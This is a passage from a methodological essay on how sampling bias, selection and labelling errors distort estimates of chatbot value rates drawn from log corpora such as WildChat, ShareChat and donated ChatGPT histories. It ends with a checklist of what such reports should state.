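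A group in the sample can also contain different kinds of requests from the group of the same name in the population. Ma and colleagues' classifier labelled some WildChat conversations "create an image", though the service offered only text chatbots. These conversations average 1.08 turns, and many may come from the template that asks for text prompts to paste into an image generator. Giving them more weight to match the population's share of image requests would treat requests for text as requests for pictures.

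Labelling errors can bias the weighted estimate even if the analyst uses the developer's own classifier. In the running example, suppose the classifier mistakes 10% of writing conversations for advice, both in the sample and in the target. Because the sample has much more writing relative to advice than the target does, these mistakes make up 31% of its "advice" group but only 6% of the target's. They lower the value rate in the sample's "advice" group from 30% to 23.9%, and the weighted estimate from 18.4% to 15.7%. An analyst can reduce the problem by checking a few hundred labels by hand in the groups with the largest weights.

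Weighting also does not correct for selection within groups, which can produce misleading results, as it did in the Xbox poll. Democrats and Republicans became more or less willing to answer at different times, which looked like voters changing their minds. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that adjusting for party affiliation as well as demographics removed much of this apparent movement in the race.

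The same could happen in a log corpus weighted by task. If a news story about leaked chats made people stop discussing their marriages on a public research site, the advice category might keep its weighted share but contain a growing proportion of questions about mortgages. The model would then seem to have become less warm. Splitting the category into relationship advice and financial advice would reveal the shift in topics.

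## Testing the corrected estimate and reporting it

In the previous section's example, the weighted estimate was 18.4%, with a 95% interval from 16.7% to 20.1%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error, and not for traffic that the corpus doesn't cover or selection that the weights don't correct for. Either could cause a larger error. An analyst can't measure these errors without the missing conversations, but can calculate how large they would have to be to change a conclusion.

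### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can set limits for any known gap in the same way as for the missing image requests in the previous section. If the 18.4% describes only typed conversations, and the other 25% of the developer's traffic is voice calls, the rate for all traffic lies between 13.8% and 38.8%. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to 12.5% to 40.1%. Labeling more typed conversations reduces the sampling error, but it can't make the range narrower than the missing share, which here is 25 percentage points.

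If we assume that the value is no more common in voice calls than in typed requests for advice, where its rate is 30%, the upper limit of the range falls from 38.8% to 21.3%. Readers can judge that assumption for themselves.

Worst-case bounds rarely show which of two models has the higher rate. If model A's observed rate is 22.5% and model B's is 19.5%, and a quarter of each model's traffic is missing, A's true rate minus B's could be anywhere from −23 to 27 percentage points. The missing share would have to be below 3% for the bounds to show that A's rate is higher.

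The method works best for a random sample with one known gap, which WildChat is not. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to figures that Potts and Sudhof quote. At that rate, it receives as many messages in five minutes as WildChat-4.8M collected in 29 months. WildChat therefore misses almost all ChatGPT traffic, so the bounds for that traffic run from about 0 to 100%.

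### How strong would the remaining selection have to be?

For a corpus like WildChat, it is more useful to ask how much selection would overturn the result. Let the selection ratio r be the chance that a conversation with the value enters the corpus, divided by the chance for a conversation without it. Selection then multiplies the odds of seeing the value by r. If the observed rate is v, the true rate is

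v / (v + r × (1 − v)).

In the running example, the weights already correct the mix of tasks, so the analyst applies the formula within each task and then combines the results using the target shares.

| Selection ratio within each task | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.3% |
| 1 (no selection) | 18.4% |
| 1.3 | 15.1% |
| 2 | 10.6% |
| 7 | 3.4% |

A claim that the model expresses the value in at least a tenth of conversations would hold for ratios up to about 2.1. Readers then have to decide whether a ratio that large is plausible.

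Differences between corpora give some idea of how strong selection could be. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 18.7% of ShareChat conversations and 3.3% of WildChat conversations, an odds ratio of nearly 7. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* found that when users replied to a claim they could check, they questioned or disputed the answer 30.3% of the time in ShareChat and 25.2% of the time in WildChat, an odds ratio of about 1.3. These ratios also reflect differences in models and tasks, and neither compares a corpus with ChatGPT as a whole. But they suggest that selection can be far stronger for a subject people like to share than for how they react to a reply, so a value tied to such a subject needs a more demanding test.

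The same arithmetic shows why comparing models can be safer than estimating a rate. If selection multiplies both models' odds by the same selection ratio r, the ratio between their odds doesn't change, and neither does their order. With true rates of 10% and 20% and a selection ratio of 2, the observed rates would be 18.2% and 33.3%. The gap would grow from 10 to about 15 percentage points, but the same model would still have the higher rate.

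The value's rate is 22.5% for model A and 19.5% for model B, so A's odds are 1.2 times B's. To erase that lead, selection would have to favour the value 1.2 times as strongly in A's conversations as in B's. That could easily happen in a corpus of shared links if, for example, A's warm replies were funnier than B's.

### Repeating the measurement in another corpus

An analyst can also apply the same labels to corpora whose users joined for different reasons. Zu did this with 4.3 million conversations, classifying the users' messages but not the models' replies. The same approach would work for value rates.

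| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with political content | 3.3% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| Same, with one user message | 2.6% | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Same, with 11 or more user messages | 12.4% | 14.3% | 28.7% |
| Political messages seeking information, writing or document work | 95.0% | 89.2% | 74.0% |
| Political conversations in which the user takes a position | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.8% |

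Most political requests to chatbots are practical in all three corpora, but the proportion of conversations that are political differs between them. Adjusting for conversation length, type of model and whether the text was in English reduced the gap in this proportion between ShareChat and WildChat only from 15.4 to 13.2 percentage points, so most of the gap must come from something else, probably the decision to share a conversation.

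Agreement between corpora is weaker evidence when they have similar biases. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both came from free research interfaces, so finding between 3% and 4% political content in each doesn't show that ordinary ChatGPT use has a similar rate. Agreement between corpora with different biases, such as one of shared links and one of donated histories, would be more convincing.

A shared method can also produce the same pattern in every corpus. Political content becomes more common in longer conversations in all three corpora, but Zu counts a conversation as political if any user message is political. As with moderation flags, that rule alone could explain the rise. If each message independently had a 2.6% chance of being political, 25% of conversations with 11 messages would count as political.

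### Recruited participants

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing participants before collecting conversations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries for PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models. PRISM includes far more information about each participant than WildChat does about its users. But the team asked participants to have some conversations about values or controversial subjects, so a value rate from PRISM partly reflects those assignments. PRISM is better suited to comparing how different people judge the models' replies.

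Recording people's own use keeps the tasks natural but brings back the observer effect. *Safety Nudges* (2026) logged the chatbot use of 45 people for two weeks through a browser extension. They had to report using chatbots for at least an hour a day and knew that researchers would collect the text.

### Donated histories

People who donate old conversations wrote most of them before any researcher asked for them. But they still choose whether to donate, and few studies show how that choice affects the sample.

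*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts. The researchers recruited adults in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. Participants had to have completed more than ten Prolific studies and use ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers later asked the donors for their Prolific records too, to see how often they had used ChatGPT to complete paid studies.

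| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the eligibility questions | 4,600 | – |
| Eligible | 2,884 | 62.7% |
| Donated a ChatGPT history | 767 | 26.6% |
| Also gave their Prolific records | 425 | 55.4% |
| Had usable records | 408 | 96.0% |

Of the final 408 people, 68.4% had used ChatGPT for help with at least one paid study. Depending on how many of the people lost earlier had done so, the share could be anywhere from 36% to 83% among all 767 people who donated histories, and from 10% to 96% among the 2,884 who were eligible.

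The true uncertainty is probably much smaller, at least for the last step. Sehgal and colleagues compared the 425 people who gave their Prolific records with the 342 who didn't, and found almost the same median ChatGPT use in both groups, about a quarter of a conversation per day. But all 767 had already donated a chat history, so the comparison can't show how they differed from the 2,117 eligible people who never donated one. Someone with embarrassing conversations would most likely drop out at that earlier step.

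*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) collected donated logs from 237 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters. It could compare donors with non-donors because both groups had answered its survey. Single people, long-standing users and those who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, while people with higher well-being and those who used the service more intensely were less likely to. A value such as comfort could therefore be too common in the donated logs, because donors tended to have lower well-being and so needed more comfort, or too rare, because the most intense users were less likely to donate.

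The study adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model. One equation predicts who donates, and the main analysis includes a correction term based on that prediction. The term is meant to account for unmeasured traits that affect both donating and the outcome. The result depends on assumptions about how those traits are distributed, and it can be fragile unless some variable affects donating without affecting the outcome.

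Donation studies can rarely give a true response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a study in which chatbots interviewed people, notes the same problem with its volunteer panels and instead reports the number of people at each stage, from 1,103 survey responses to 571 usable interviews. Donation studies can do the same. The 26.6% in the table is a completion rate among eligible people, some of whom may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to privacy.

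Other donated samples have different gaps. Karnam and colleagues required a conversation history from every participant and paid $5 for it, but don't report how many people declined. Their 300 donors were 61% men, and 30% paid for ChatGPT Plus. They say their figures indicate trends and aren't precise population estimates. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collected full histories from 36 students who answered campus flyers. It recorded no demographics, so nobody can weight the sample by age or field of study.

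The same donors can also appear in more than one paper. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, analysed histories from 766 Prolific participants in the same three countries. These participants are probably almost the same people as the 767 above, so agreement between the two papers wouldn't count as independent replication.

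Full histories allow a test that most log corpora can't support. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used data from the 1,252 donors from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan mentioned in the previous section. A language model rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies in 15,555 health conversations and judged between 20.6% and 26.3% of the conversations high-risk, depending on the country.

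The researchers then gave the rating model what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a medical condition. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 points, more than twice the largest difference between countries. Information hidden from the labeller can therefore affect this share more than the users' country does. Most of WildChat's apparent users have only one conversation, so an analyst could rarely repeat this test there.

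### The dispute over WildChat

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn from WildChat. Potts and Sudhof write that it captures "the full range of how people actually use AI". Hicke and Tomlinson warn that results and tools derived from it may not generalise to the average chatbot user. *AI Fiction in the Wild* defends it as a "unique public dataset" that offers a view of user behaviour usually available only to companies.

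The claim about the full range is too strong. WildChat's text-only service couldn't attract requests for voice or images, and a dataset can cover many uses without containing them in realistic proportions. Potts and Sudhof's own results show why proportions matter. Overall, 79% of failures were invisible, meaning the user didn't complain, but in conversations with more than one exchange the share was only 50%.

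Someone who sends a single message has no chance to object to the reply, and 63% of the conversations in the sample had only one exchange. Suppose all failures in single-exchange conversations are invisible, along with half of those in longer conversations. In a product where single-exchange conversations account for 20% of failures, 60% of failures would then be invisible. The 79% figure therefore partly reflects how short WildChat's conversations are.

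Potts and Sudhof also sent 2,000 of the prompts to newer models. These models failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible. The test used only single-exchange conversations, which almost guaranteed the second result.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* has a sounder case for using WildChat because its central claim is that people use chatbots to generate fiction, and WildChat contains many examples. Its estimate that more than a third of English conversations involve fiction applies only to WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson also had a good reason to use WildChat despite their warning. Microsoft couldn't release the Copilot conversations, but it could release code and labels for WildChat so that others could check the method.

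### Which claims need a representative sample

An analyst needs only some real conversations and correct labels to show that a behaviour exists. Showing that it is absent is much harder. If none of 10,000 randomly drawn conversations contains the behaviour, its rate is probably below 0.03%, but this bound applies only to the population the analyst sampled.

Estimating a rate requires a representative sample, or weights that correct for all the selection that matters. Ranking a model's most common values requires the same, because each value has its own selection ratio. If users share funny replies more readily than careful ones, humour may rank above caution in a corpus of shared links even if the model expresses caution more often.

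Comparing two models on one value requires only that selection affects both equally and that their users bring similar requests. Random assignment, as in Chatbot Arena, makes both conditions much more likely to hold, though the result still describes only Arena's visitors. Measuring a trend requires selection to stay the same over time, which is a strong assumption for a public website.

A before-and-after comparison can validly estimate the effect of a sudden event even if the dataset's users aren't typical, provided the mix of users didn't change at the same moment for another reason. Zu compared American WildChat conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election. Among political conversations, the share in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points. Elsewhere the rise was 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

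### A model of disclosure

Zu's paper is a good model for reporting on log corpora. It includes a table of how conversations entered each corpus and how that affects interpretation. For instance, Zu treats ShareChat as evidence about public sharing rather than ordinary private use. Zu also publishes the full labelling prompts, the model versions and the rules for failed labels.

The paper also shows which findings depend on the labeller. When Zu replaced the labels from GPT-4.1 mini with labels from Claude Haiku 4.5, the rise in political content after the election call shrank from 3.7 points to 0.2. The rise in position-taking was 8.5 points with one set of labels and 9.2 with the other, so Zu treats it as the stronger finding.

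To check the labels, Zu coded 3,000 messages by hand. The main labeller found 92.3% of the political messages but also marked 20.7% of the others as political. An analyst can't use these error rates directly in the correction formula from the section on language, because they would turn a corpus rate of 3.9% into a negative number. Zu deliberately included many political and borderline messages in the test, so errors are more common there than in the corpus. The correction requires error rates from a random sample, or from a test set reweighted to resemble one.

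Detailed reporting lets readers find problems that the author didn't discuss. Zu's WildChat sample has 3,176,122 conversations, only about 24,000 fewer than the public version of WildChat-4.8M. Hicke and Tomlinson found that repeated templates account for 39% of WildChat-4.8M, so most of that traffic must still be in Zu's denominator. If none of it is political, the rate of political conversations in the remaining data is about 5.4%, not 3.3%.

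The election also falls in the period that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded because of scripted traffic. Zu reports no jump in the number of American conversations when the election was called, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from a 95% fall to a nearly fourteenfold rise. A script sending neutral political texts could have stopped that week, which would have raised the share of conversations in which users took a position.

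Other checks are more reassuring. At three false dates before the election, the estimated jumps were all close to 1 point or less, and average conversation length barely changed at the real date. Repeating the analysis without templated conversations would be a better test than the one based on volume.

### What a report must state

A report of a value rate should include:

1. The target population, with its products, countries and dates, and whether the rate counts users, conversations or messages.
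2. The name, version and download date of the corpus, and how conversations entered it.
3. The number of conversations before and after each filter, and the value rate at both points where it can be measured.
4. The model snapshots that wrote the replies, with the number of conversations for each.
5. The definition of the value, the labelling prompt and model, the number of failed labels, and error rates for each main language.
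6. The numerator and denominator of every rate.
7. The number of users or addresses, the share of conversations from the most active ones, and an interval that allows for repeated users.
8. The rate before and after weighting, the source and version of the population shares, the largest weight and the effective sample size.
9. The share of the target population that the data can't cover, with worst-case bounds.
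10. The selection ratio that would overturn the main conclusion, and a reason to think the real one is smaller.
11. The same rate in a second corpus with different selection, or a statement that nobody has measured it.
12. For recruited or donated samples, the payment, the entry requirements and the number of people at each stage.
13. Which conclusions apply only to the corpus and which extend to the target population.
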